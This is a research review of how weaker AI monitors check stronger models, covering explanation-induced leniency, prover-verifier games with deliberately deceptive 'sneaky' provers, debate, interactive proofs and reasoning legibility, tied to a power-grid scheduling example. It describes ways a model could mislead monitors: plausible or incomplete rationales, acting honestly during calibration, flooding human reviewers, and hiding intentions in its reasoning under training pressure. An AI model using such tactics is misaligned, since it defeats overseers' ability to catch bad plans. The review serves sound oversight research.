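*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) measured how monitors' verdicts change when they can read a model's reasoning. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 500 short factual questions, 23.2% of them correctly. Ten monitors then said whether they were certain that each answer was correct, once seeing only the answer and once seeing the reasoning too. The table covers five of these monitors. It converts the published figures from shares of all answers to shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers, and counts anything short of "certain" as a rejection.

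| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected: answer only | Wrong answers rejected: with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only | Right answers rejected: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 19% | 16% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 26% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 77% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 9% | 44% |

Tu and colleagues class two of their monitors, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 70B, as weak. Both were larger than the model they were checking, but they accepted many more wrong answers once they saw the reasoning. The result was similar in mathematics, where Qwen3-14B judged a balanced set of 140 answers to competition problems and accepted 34% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it.

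Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% with the reasoning, and Tu and colleagues argue that the strong monitors can use the reasoning as evidence. But Claude also rejected far more right answers, and because three-quarters of the answers in the set are wrong, rejecting more answers improves accuracy by itself. I calculated from the published figures that Claude's d′ was about 1.9 without the reasoning and 1.6 with it, while DeepSeek's was 1.5 and 1.4. The set has only 116 right answers, so these differences could be due to chance, but they don't show better discrimination. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong, as in the grid example, the same rates of rejecting right and wrong answers would have cut Claude's accuracy from 89% to 60%.

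The strong monitors' suspicion mostly disappeared when a stronger model wrote the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same kind of question without being asked to persuade anyone. GPT-4o rejected 83% of DeepSeek's wrong answers when it saw only the answer, and 13% when it also saw the reasoning. For Claude, the figures were 88% and 37%. Of these tests, this one is closest to monitor-only routing, in which a capable model explains itself to a less knowledgeable monitor.

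Monitors also reacted to how smoothly the reasoning read. When Tu and colleagues put true but irrelevant sentences at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. A monitor might therefore reject good schedules from an honest planning model that explains itself clumsily.

The monitors in these tests were models from 2024 and 2025, and they had to give a verdict without first reasoning in writing. An operator in late 2026 could use a newer monitor and let it reason first, so the exact percentages may not apply.

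### Ordinary explanations work as well as persuasion

In Tu and colleagues' main tests, each answer came with the reasoning that had produced it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead held the answers fixed and changed only the explanation. Fourteen monitors judged answers to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that models often misread. They could always see the image, so they could check each answer without relying on the explanation. Each explanation was 80 to 100 words long and was either a plain justification, working reasoning, or an argument that a model had written using one of 41 persuasion techniques. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

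| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Working reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

All three kinds of explanation lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 13 points. On average, the criterion moved towards acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45, with no detectable change in discrimination between right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so it does not reflect most of the drop in rejections of wrong answers.

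Deliberate persuasion misled monitors no more than a plain justification of a wrong answer did. Cai and colleagues also had three models rate how much persuasive rhetoric each technique produced, and the ratings did not correlate with how much the technique misled monitors. An operator therefore can't solve the problem by filtering out manipulative language.

An explanation has to support the particular answer to make monitors more lenient. Vague text with no relevant content made them slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter. When monitors had called an answer "definitely incorrect" when shown no explanation, they accepted it 36–39% of the time after a plausible explanation was added, and 10% of the time after the vague text was added.

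Knowing the right answer only partly protected monitors from persuasive explanations. Cai and colleagues built a second set of 70 easy questions, which the monitors answered correctly 93.2% of the time, and paired them with deliberately wrong answers. The monitors rejected 84% of these answers without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one. Even a monitor that had answered every question correctly rejected 6 percentage points fewer when the wrong answers came with persuasive explanations.

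The effect varied widely among monitors. The eight open-weight monitors lost about 20 points on average, and four of the six commercial ones lost between 4 and 13. The other two improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected slightly more wrong answers when it saw explanations, and GPT-5.6 Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though it also became more accepting on a separate set of images. An operator can test candidate monitors for this weakness before choosing one. The task was hard, however, since the average monitor rejected fewer than half the wrong answers even without explanations. Cai and colleagues also ran the commercial models at their lowest reasoning settings. When they asked monitors to reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers.

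If explanations only make a monitor more willing to accept, the operator could compensate by setting a stricter threshold for acceptance. In the invented example, this would restore a hit rate of about 79% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. But that is no better than the monitor did without explanations, so the operator would gain nothing by sending it the explanations.

The right correction is also hard to find. When Cai and colleagues told monitors to be conservative about accepting answers, the rate at which one model rejected wrong answers rose by 22.7 points, more than offsetting the effect of the explanations, but another model's rate fell by 1 point. Telling monitors to answer the question themselves first helped less on average. An acceptance threshold that suits ordinary explanations may also be too low for a model that has learned which explanations the monitor tends to accept.

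### Checking the conclusion instead of the argument

A monitor can give the right verdict on a solution without having followed the argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish getting the verdict right from following the argument. Three leading models each answered 79 very hard physics questions in numbered steps, which produced 237 solutions with no planted mistakes. Physicists and AI models then checked whether each final answer was right and which step, if any, contained the first error. 130 solutions were sound throughout, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a mistake in the reasoning.

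Eight monitors judged whether each solution contained an error. The researchers scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The monitors averaged 0.637 when they saw only the question and the solution, and 0.796 when the researchers also gave them the correct final answer and told them it was correct.

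The monitors could have achieved this large improvement by comparing final answers, without getting better at checking physics. About a third of the gain came from passing more of the sound solutions, whose answers matched the reference. The rest came from flagging more of the solutions with wrong answers, an increase of 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with right answers and faulty reasoning, the share flagged changed by −8 points (95% interval −20 to +3). The monitors had been warned that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 0.888 on this test, well above the monitors' average.

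Yeadon and colleagues then took solutions that had reached a wrong answer and gave seven of the monitors that same wrong answer as the correct reference. The share flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference, and 39 points lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a monitor without a reference had identified the exact faulty step, but with the false reference it passed the solution in 98 of them. The flagging rate of Fable 5, the most capable monitor, fell from 83% to 19%.

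Monitors also found faults that weren't there when they were given a wrong reference answer. The share of sound solutions they flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a specific step in the middle of the reasoning, which made its explanation look carefully checked. A reference answer can be wrong without any deception. Of the 99 questions Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had official answers that were wrong or physically defective.

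The figure without a reference answer is the relevant one for the grid operator, because nobody has a trusted answer about which schedule is best. The eight monitors averaged 0.637, but four scored below 0.6, and Fable 5, which isn't really a weaker monitor, scored 0.844.

Of the 24 solutions with right answers and faulty reasoning, only two had a mistake that undermined the argument for the answer. The rest had mistaken side remarks, slips that were later repaired, or numerical errors that made no difference. An operator who gets a sound schedule for a slightly wrong reason has lost little. These cases matter more as a test of whether the monitor reads the argument, because the argument is the only evidence it will have if a bad schedule looks normal.

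Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, report a similar weakness when the faults are artificial. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step, and had a language model rewrite one step in each so that it no longer followed from what came before. They showed three monitors either the altered step and everything before it, or the whole solution. They also showed the monitors the unaltered originals.

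| Monitor | Single step: altered ones flagged | Single step: originals flagged | Whole solution: altered ones flagged | Whole solution: originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

The monitors caught around nine in ten faults when they read whole solutions, but they also flagged 40–55% of the solutions without faults. Checking one step at a time doesn't avoid this, because the false alarms add up. A monitor that wrongly flags 10.4% of steps would flag about three-quarters of sound 13-step solutions if its mistakes were independent. When Yeadon and colleagues had their monitors judge each solution step by step, balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.637 to 0.614.

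Monitors also have trouble locating faults. Mittal and Arike's monitors identified the exact step in 56–68% of the altered solutions. On the naturally occurring physics errors, they averaged 26% without a reference answer. A message such as "Withheld: transformer overload, week nine" may therefore point the engineers to the wrong week. They can check the claim against their own data, but finding no overload in week nine would not show that the other weeks are safe.

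Monitors were worst at noticing what a solution left out. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the middle steps and asked the monitors to score completeness from 0 to 4, and the scores still averaged about 3. The exact size of the error is uncertain because GPT-4.1 supplied the reference scores and was also one of the monitors tested. But it is worrying that monitors overrate incomplete solutions, since the easiest way to make a good case for schedule 11 is to leave out the overload.

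### Where checking is easier than solving

A weaker monitor could still be adequate if checking is easier than solving, as it clearly is for some tasks. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives factorisation and convex optimisation as examples. Convex optimisation covers many problems of finding the cheapest plan under given limits. A solver can supply its plan with a dual certificate, a set of numbers that lets a program calculate a lower bound on the cost of any plan. If the proposed plan's cost equals that bound, the program has shown, without searching for alternatives, that no plan is cheaper. Maintenance scheduling is not convex, because a line is either out in a given week or it isn't, so the bound may be lower than the cost of any real schedule. The operator could still use it to calculate how much more schedule 11 could cost than the cheapest schedule.

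Language models have a smaller advantage when they check ordinary answers. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions. The models recognised right answers more reliably when the problem was easy. On problems of medium difficulty, their success at checking rose steadily with their ability to solve such problems, so checking was not a separate skill that a weak model could have.

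The same study found that stronger models' errors are harder to detect. When the solver was strong, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a monitor than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much. A weaker solver makes more mistakes, but the monitor catches more of them. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 76%. The operator might therefore lose little by using a less powerful planner whose mistakes the monitor can recognise.

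*Hard2Verify* (2025), a test using very difficult mathematics, is more encouraging. Three leading models checked their own solutions step by step, and on nearly every problem they judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. *Hard2Verify* cautiously concludes that a monitor may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks. But a model that approved every step would get the same score for checking as for writing, so a higher score shows only that the errors it caught outnumbered its false alarms. And because each model checked its own work, the test did not include a weaker monitor.

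In the grid example, the amount of work needed to check the rationale depends on the claim. The monitor can check that schedule 4 overloads a particular transformer in week nine with one simulation, but it has to simulate all 26 weeks to check that schedule 11 has no unsafe week. Confirming that the rationale omits nothing important requires the monitor to identify any missing considerations itself, which is most of the work of solving the problem. Like a fixed program, the monitor also cannot determine from the text whether a new data centre will open early.

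### Monitors that can decline to judge

A monitor that recognises its limits could return "unsure" instead of guessing, but greater ability doesn't guarantee this. *AbstentionBench* (2025) measured how often models decline to answer questions when they should, and models with higher accuracy on other questions were no better at it.

The simplest way to find out whether a monitor can judge an explanation is to ask how confident it is. Yeadon and colleagues had each monitor estimate the probability that a solution contained an error. They then measured how often a faulty solution got a higher estimate than a sound one, where guessing gives 50%. Fable 5 scored 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 82%. The three weakest monitors scored between 47% and 54%, so their estimates were almost useless for telling faulty solutions from sound ones. A rule that escalates low-confidence cases would therefore work best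 with the stronger monitors, where it is least needed.

A more careful method is to calibrate the monitor on cases with known answers. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives a monitor two chances to decide. The monitor first judges an answer from its own knowledge, and its verdict stands if its uncertainty score is below a threshold. Otherwise, software searches the web and the monitor judges again using the results. If the new verdict doesn't meet a second threshold, the monitor abstains.

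The researchers choose the thresholds using cases that people or a reference answer have already settled. For each candidate pair of thresholds, they count the verdicts that would stand and the errors among them, then calculate an upper limit on the true error rate that allows for chance in the sample. For example, if 299 verdicts stand and all are correct, the true error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. They choose the pair that lets the most verdicts stand while keeping this limit below a target. Because trying many pairs makes a lucky result more likely, they also report a stricter version that corrects for the search.

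In one test with a target error rate of 20%, the monitor settled about 45% of trivia questions without a search. That target would be far too loose for a power grid, and a stricter one requires more cases with known outcomes. An operator who picks one schedule a season will never collect 299 of them. The operator could simulate them, but then the monitor's calibration would cover only the kinds of fault the simulation can represent. The error rate also counts wrongly rejected answers together with wrongly accepted ones, although a grid operator would mind wrongly accepted answers much more.

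The guarantee assumes that new cases and the calibration set are, in effect, random draws from the same pool. That is reasonable for trivia questions, but a hostile model could explain itself honestly during calibration and give a misleading rationale later. The calculated limit would then no longer apply.

The search step does suit monitor-only routing. Badshah and colleagues' software bases its searches only on the question, so the model being checked cannot influence what the monitor looks up. A grid monitor could retrieve load forecasts and equipment ratings in the same way. If the monitor instead wrote web searches after reading the rationale, the model would gain a new channel to the outside world.

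### What happens to the cases a monitor cannot decide

A person or another system has to handle the cases the monitor marks "unsure". Badshah and colleagues propose human review but did not implement it. Having engineers read the 2,000-token rationale in each of these cases defeats the purpose of monitor-only routing, because up to about 33,200 bits reach them per unsure case, compared with 4.1 bits in other cases. If the monitor is unsure about 5% of 1,000 queries, staff will read 50 rationales, or about 75,000 words.

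A low average rate of referral to people offers little protection, because the model can influence which cases are referred. It can get its argument to human readers at any time by writing a rationale that the monitor can't easily assess. The engineers would then have to judge the hardest cases without a useful verdict from the monitor. Earlier experiments give little reason to expect them to do much better than the monitor, since readers who could not work out exam answers themselves accepted 58% of the wrong answers that came with a justification.

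The operator can handle these cases in other ways. The bit counts below assume that every result still arrives at a fixed time.

| What happens when the monitor is unsure | Most that reaches the staff per query | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read the rationale | About 33,200 bits | The model can trigger it |
| Staff get the schedule number, one of 20 fixed reasons and the week | 13.0 bits | The monitor may name the wrong week |
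| Staff get the schedule number and run their own simulations | 5.0 bits | It takes time and cannot test every premise |
| A stronger monitor reads the rationale and decides | 4.1 bits | The operator may have less reason to trust it |
| A separate reviewer reads the rationale and returns accept or reject | 4.1 bits | The argument may persuade the reviewer |
| The answer counts as rejected, and the default schedule applies | 4.1 bits | The operator loses the model's help in hard cases |

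Staff simulations are the best first step for the grid because they need less than one extra bit and use data the model did not supply. If the doubt is about a premise, such as the data centre opening early, the monitor can pick "disputed forecast" from the fixed list and an engineer can phone the company building the data centre. Neither step requires anyone to read the model's prose.

A separate human reviewer makes sense when the decision depends on the argument itself. The reviewer takes over the monitor's role, so the narrow channel still protects the rest of the staff, but the reviewer is fully exposed to the AI's explanation. The operator can reduce the risk by choosing someone with no authority over switching and allowing them to send back only a verdict, though informal conversations with colleagues are harder to prevent.

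The operator can also send the reviewer a random sample of the cases that the monitor accepted. If the reviewer checks them against independent data, the sample shows how many bad answers the monitor misses, and each case can be used for calibration. The model can't avoid the sample by writing rationales that the monitor readily accepts. To stop the model from flooding the reviewer with hard cases, the operator can limit escalations for the season and use the default schedule once the model reaches that limit.

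## Producing explanations that a weaker monitor can check

Operators can help a monitor decide more cases by getting the powerful model to explain itself in a form the monitor can check. They can train the model to write explanations that a small monitor judges accurately, or have a second model give the monitor counterarguments. Both methods change what the monitor reads, while people still receive only the answer and the monitor's verdict.

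### Prover-verifier games

In a prover-verifier game, a strong, untrusted *prover* argues for an answer and a weaker, trusted *verifier* decides whether to accept it. Interactive proofs have the same two roles, but mathematicians design the verifier's questions. In prover-verifier games, both players are neural networks that learn through training what counts as evidence.

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rewarded a verifier for answering yes-or-no questions correctly and a prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that was correct. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of a plus sign, and the verifier learned to look there. When the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing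 patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. Verifiers that had trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

Training aims for an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing its strategy. A good equilibrium is also *complete*, meaning that a prover can always convince the verifier when the true answer is "yes", and *sound*, meaning that no prover can convince it when the true answer is "no".

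Anil and colleagues proved that the order of play determines whether an equilibrium has these properties. The verifier must commit to a way of checking before it sees the question, and the prover then looks for its best reply. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. If the verifier sees the question first, it can commit to the right answer without learning to check anything. If both choose at once, they can get stuck in an equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover. Operators should therefore assume that the powerful model will adapt to whatever monitor it faces.

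The proof assumes that training could produce a complete and sound verifier. Nobody knows whether a weak monitor can be such a verifier for arguments about maintenance schedules.

### A helpful prover and a deceptive one

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models that solve grade-school mathematics problems. The prover and verifier both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. In the main experiments, the prover's initial training used about 1,000 times as much computing power as the verifier's.

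In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on solutions known to be right or wrong until it scores the right ones higher. They then hold the verifier fixed and train the prover, instructing it to be "helpful" half the time and "sneaky" the other half. The prover writes several solutions to a problem, and its reward for each depends on its role, whether the answer is correct, and how the verifier's score compares with the average for that batch.

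| Role | Answer | Score above average | Score below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right | Reward equal to the margin | −1 |
| Helpful | Wrong | Penalty equal to the margin | −1 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | Reward equal to the margin | −1 |
| Sneaky | Right | Penalty equal to the margin | −1 |

In the next round, the verifier trains on the sneaky prover's convincing wrong solutions, so the same trick stops working and the sneaky prover has to learn another. The goal is an equilibrium in which the helpful prover can convince the verifier of every right answer and the sneaky prover cannot convince it of any wrong one.

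Because of the flat penalty, the prover's first priority is to convince the verifier. When Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that prioritized the answer instead, the verifier's resistance to deception did not improve consistently. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

### What the training gained and cost

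In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues compared this method with training a model only to get right answers. That model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

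After the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover solved more problems than the original model, and contractors judged its solutions as accurately as the original model's. But training for correct answers alone raised accuracy twice as much. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax". For an operator, it means a planner whose reasons are easier to check may choose worse schedules.

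The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new sneaky provers against it. When the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, these provers could still deceive it until the fourth round. When it was a hundredth of the prover's size, none learned to deceive it within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. This is evidence that the verifier became more resistant to a few kinds of attack, but the researchers say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every possible prover.

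The errors that survived were subtler. In one problem, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early deceptive solution got Shawna's age right but then gave 9 × 5 as 36. A later one did the arithmetic correctly but set up the problem wrongly, multiplying Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made the father 75. In a grid rationale, the equivalent would be a correct power-flow calculation that starts from the wrong load forecast.

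There are two obstacles to using this method for the grid. First, the training needs problems with known right answers, which the operator doesn't have for real maintenance schedules. It could train on simulated grids with known faults, but Kirchner and colleagues used only one set of fairly easy problems, so they could not tell whether the benefit carries over to other subjects. Second, the helpful and sneaky provers were a single model given different instructions, so training a planning model this way would give it practice at deceiving the kind of monitor that later checks it. An operator could train two separate models and keep the sneaky one only for testing monitors.

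### How large the capability gap can be

Kirchner and colleagues also varied the verifier's size, which they measured by the computing power used in its initial training.

| Verifier's computing power relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal | Accurate prover, but poor legibility, and a verifier that did not become harder to fool |
| About 1/60 to 1/1,000 | Much the same training pattern throughout, with a verifier that became harder to fool |
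| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, with a weak prover and poor legibility |

A verifier that is too weak may be unable to check the solutions. The failure when the prover and verifier are the same size is more surprising. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, which makes it hard for the verifier to become reliable. They also warn that better training settings might have prevented the failures at both ends of the size range.

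The 1,000-fold figure is not a general safety margin. A small model can follow grade-school arithmetic even if a much larger model wrote it, but the case for a maintenance schedule depends on facts and calculations that a small model may not have. The operator would have to measure the usable gap between planner and monitor on its own task, and again whenever it upgraded the planner.

### A separate model to write the explanation

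The loss in accuracy may occur because the model works out its answer in the same text that the verifier judges. Training then penalizes methods that help the model solve the problem but that the verifier can't follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the reader.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver only to get correct answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to turn the solver's work into a proof that a small verifier would accept, without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator was given the correct answer so it could avoid giving it, and learned to write convincing proofs of wrong answers.

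The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same base model reached only 22.3%. Part of that difference may come from the ordinary prover having to write its proof without reasoning first. The experiment used small, old models. Kim and Lee observed that the text became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

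Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, even if it changes the solver's reasons. If the solver chose schedule 11 after overlooking an overload, the translator could supply a neat argument for schedule 11 that never mentions the transformer. Monitors already accept more wrong answers when they come with plausible justifications like this one. The sneaky translator's examples should make the verifier less likely to accept misleading arguments, but an operator should still give the monitor the solver's working reasoning as well.

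### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* in 2018. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, because a dishonest debater has to defend every step of its case, while its opponent only has to find one false step and show it to the judge.

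Debate could save the monitor from simulating all 26 weeks of schedule 11. A second copy of the planning model, rewarded for defeating the case for schedule 11, could identify the transformer that is overloaded in week nine, and the monitor would only have to check that claim. Debate also helps with omissions, which monitors have difficulty noticing, because finding them can help the opponent win.

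The argument for honesty fails if the judge can't settle the disputed point. If the debaters disagree about whether a new data centre will open early, the monitor may favour whichever answer sounds more plausible. A dishonest debater can also build an argument with so many steps that its opponent can detect that the conclusion is wrong but can't locate the error. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and some have designed new forms of debate to limit the problem. Others have shown that if a judge makes systematic mistakes, dishonest debaters may win by exploiting them.

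Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, review the experiments so far. In 2024, Khan and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and helped more when the researchers had optimised the debaters to be persuasive. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested debates without this private information, and the judges did not consistently do better than when they answered alone. Work from 2026 found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

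These results are consistent with each other if debate helps mainly by bringing the judge relevant facts. A debater who can read a text hidden from the judge can quote the passage that settles the question. When the judge has the same facts as the debaters but reasons less well, the judge still has to follow their reasoning. Grid planning involves both situations, since a monitor can look up a rating that a debater cites but may not understand why one combination of outages is dangerous.

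#### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people and several language models on claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Each judge first chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. For comparison, other judges took part in "consultancy", in which they questioned a single model that argued for one assigned answer, right or wrong.

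| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The human gain is statistically significant but smaller than it looks. Guessing at random between the two options after the debate would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to about 50%, not far below the 57.6% that people reached. The 507 people were split across five experiments, so each result rests on only about a hundred people. When several human judges voted and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

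Model judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and Claude Sonnet 4's drop may be due to chance. Both models in the table could answer most of the questions correctly before reading anything, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it. This makes the experiment a poor guide to questions that a monitor can't answer. It does show that adding an opponent doesn't guarantee better verdicts, even from fairly capable models. Using more model judges did not significantly improve accuracy either.

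Debate may be more useful for training than for checking single answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues for using it in training. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which training with debate reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback. In another 2026 study, training debaters against a weaker judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

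#### What debate does to the channel

Debate gives the monitor more persuasive text to read. If two copies of the planning model each write a 2,000-token case, the monitor receives up to about 66,400 bits, twice as much as before, and later rounds add more. If the operator releases only the winning schedule or "withheld", the staff still receive at most 4.1 bits.

A good reason to combine debate with monitor-only routing is that a person who watched the debate would face two skilled persuaders, and the more persuasive one might be dishonest. If the monitor judges instead, the debaters can influence people only through its verdict. But the operator then depends on model judges, which have gained less from debate than human judges have.

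### Questioning a single prover

A monitor can also cross-examine one model instead of comparing the arguments of two. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes interactive proofs with a single prover as an alternative to debate, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies neural networks as both provers and verifiers.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) gives the basic calculation. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim survives one round of questions. After T rounds, the chance that the verifier accepts it is at most

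q^T.

If the monitor's chance q of missing an error in each round is 0.5, its chance of missing the error in all five rounds is about 3%. More rounds help only if the monitor has a real chance of catching the error in each one. If it doesn't know that old transformers can't always carry their rated load, q may be close to 1, and the monitor could miss a false claim about their capacity even after a hundred questions.

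*Trust but Verify* says that the conditions for this guarantee do not automatically hold when the verifier is a language model that no longer learns. The method did well on hard chemistry and physics questions, where the verifier knew enough to keep challenging the prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the related criticism that most work in the wider field either uses checking to train a model or assumes the checker makes no mistakes.

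### Legibility, coverage and usefulness to a weaker model

To measure whether any of these methods has made the reasoning easier to check, an operator can use two ratings that Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind collect from a language model, each on a scale from 0 to 4. *Legibility* is how easily the person who asked the question could follow the text, and *coverage* is how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains.

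A text can score high on one scale and low on the other. If an English-speaking engineer gets complete reasoning in Chinese, its legibility is 0 but its coverage can be 4. If the model writes in clear English that it will study the schedules and then names number 11, the legibility is high but the coverage is close to 0. Wrong turns don't lower either score as long as the text remains easy to follow and includes the necessary steps.

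Emmons and colleagues rated only correct answers to hard questions, because a model may not need to write down its real reasoning for an easy question, and its text on a failed one may be confused only because its reasoning was. They tested the rater by damaging good texts. Encoding the words lowered the legibility score, while deleting an important step lowered coverage but often left legibility unchanged. Five leading models of 2025 scored at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage.

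These scores may be too generous for a weak monitor. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models longer and longer openings of a stronger model's reasoning, measured how often the weak models could finish the problem from each one, and averaged the results into a score called transfer utility. The study covered 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 open models, on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions.

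GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked 11th for transfer utility. It had scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage on the DeepMind scales. The results likely differ partly because the two studies used some different questions, and partly because a capable rater can fill in a missing step without noticing it, whereas a weak model gets stuck.

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that more accurate models tend to have lower transfer utility, but the correlation is only −0.39 and there are clear exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were both among the four most accurate models, yet ranked first and third for transfer utility. Both also wrote at length, which is consistent with OpenAI's finding that monitors do better with longer reasoning. An operator willing to pay for more text may be able to keep a strong planner.

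The researchers also had weak monitors look for wrong solutions and scored the monitors with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a monitor flags most of the wrong solutions and few of the right ones. On naturally occurring errors in mathematics, monitors scored 0.85 with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, 0.80 with Kimi-K2-Thinking's, 0.63 with GPT-OSS-20B's and only 0.47 with that of the larger GPT-OSS-120B. These errors came from problems that most of the models had failed, so differences in difficulty may account for some of the gap.

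The benefit depended on the subject. On logic questions, reasoning with higher transfer utility reduced false alarms but did not help monitors catch more errors. On science questions, it had no reliable benefit after the researchers controlled for length. Roytburg and colleagues attribute the science result to the monitors' missing knowledge, since a monitor can rework a calculation but can't derive a fact about chemistry from an argument that uses it.

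### Training pressure on working reasoning

Prover-verifier games reward a model for satisfying a monitor. This reward is reasonable for a justification, which the model writes for a reader anyway, but applying it to the reasoning the model uses to reach its answer can make that reasoning useless as evidence of its intentions. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for expressing bad intentions in its reasoning led it to hide them, while some of the misbehaviour continued.

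OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure directly on a model's working reasoning. If users need a presentable version, a separate model can summarize the reasoning. The same division would work for the grid, where the operator could train a translator's justifications against a monitor and leave the planner's own reasoning out of the reward.

Avoiding training pressure on a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep it monitorable. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became less monitorable, apparently without such pressure. Training for short answers can also remove steps that the monitor still needs but the model doesn't.

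#### Training for informative reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to improve working reasoning without rewarding it for pleasing a monitor. They reward reasoning that makes the model's output more predictable, as measured by the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the question. They want this quantity to be large, whereas an operator wants the mutual information between the rationale and what staff conclude from it to be small.

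Suppose the planning model writes four separate lines of reasoning about the same schedules. After the first, it has an 80% chance of choosing schedule 11. After each of the other three, the chance is 20%. The average over all four is 35%, so if the first run ends in schedule 11, its reasoning earns

log₂(0.80 / 0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits,

which the method then divides by the length of the output. If the chance were 80% after all four, the reward would be zero, because reading the reasoning would tell a monitor nothing extra about the choice. Training concentrates on the least informative texts, so that a few very clear ones can't hide many empty ones.

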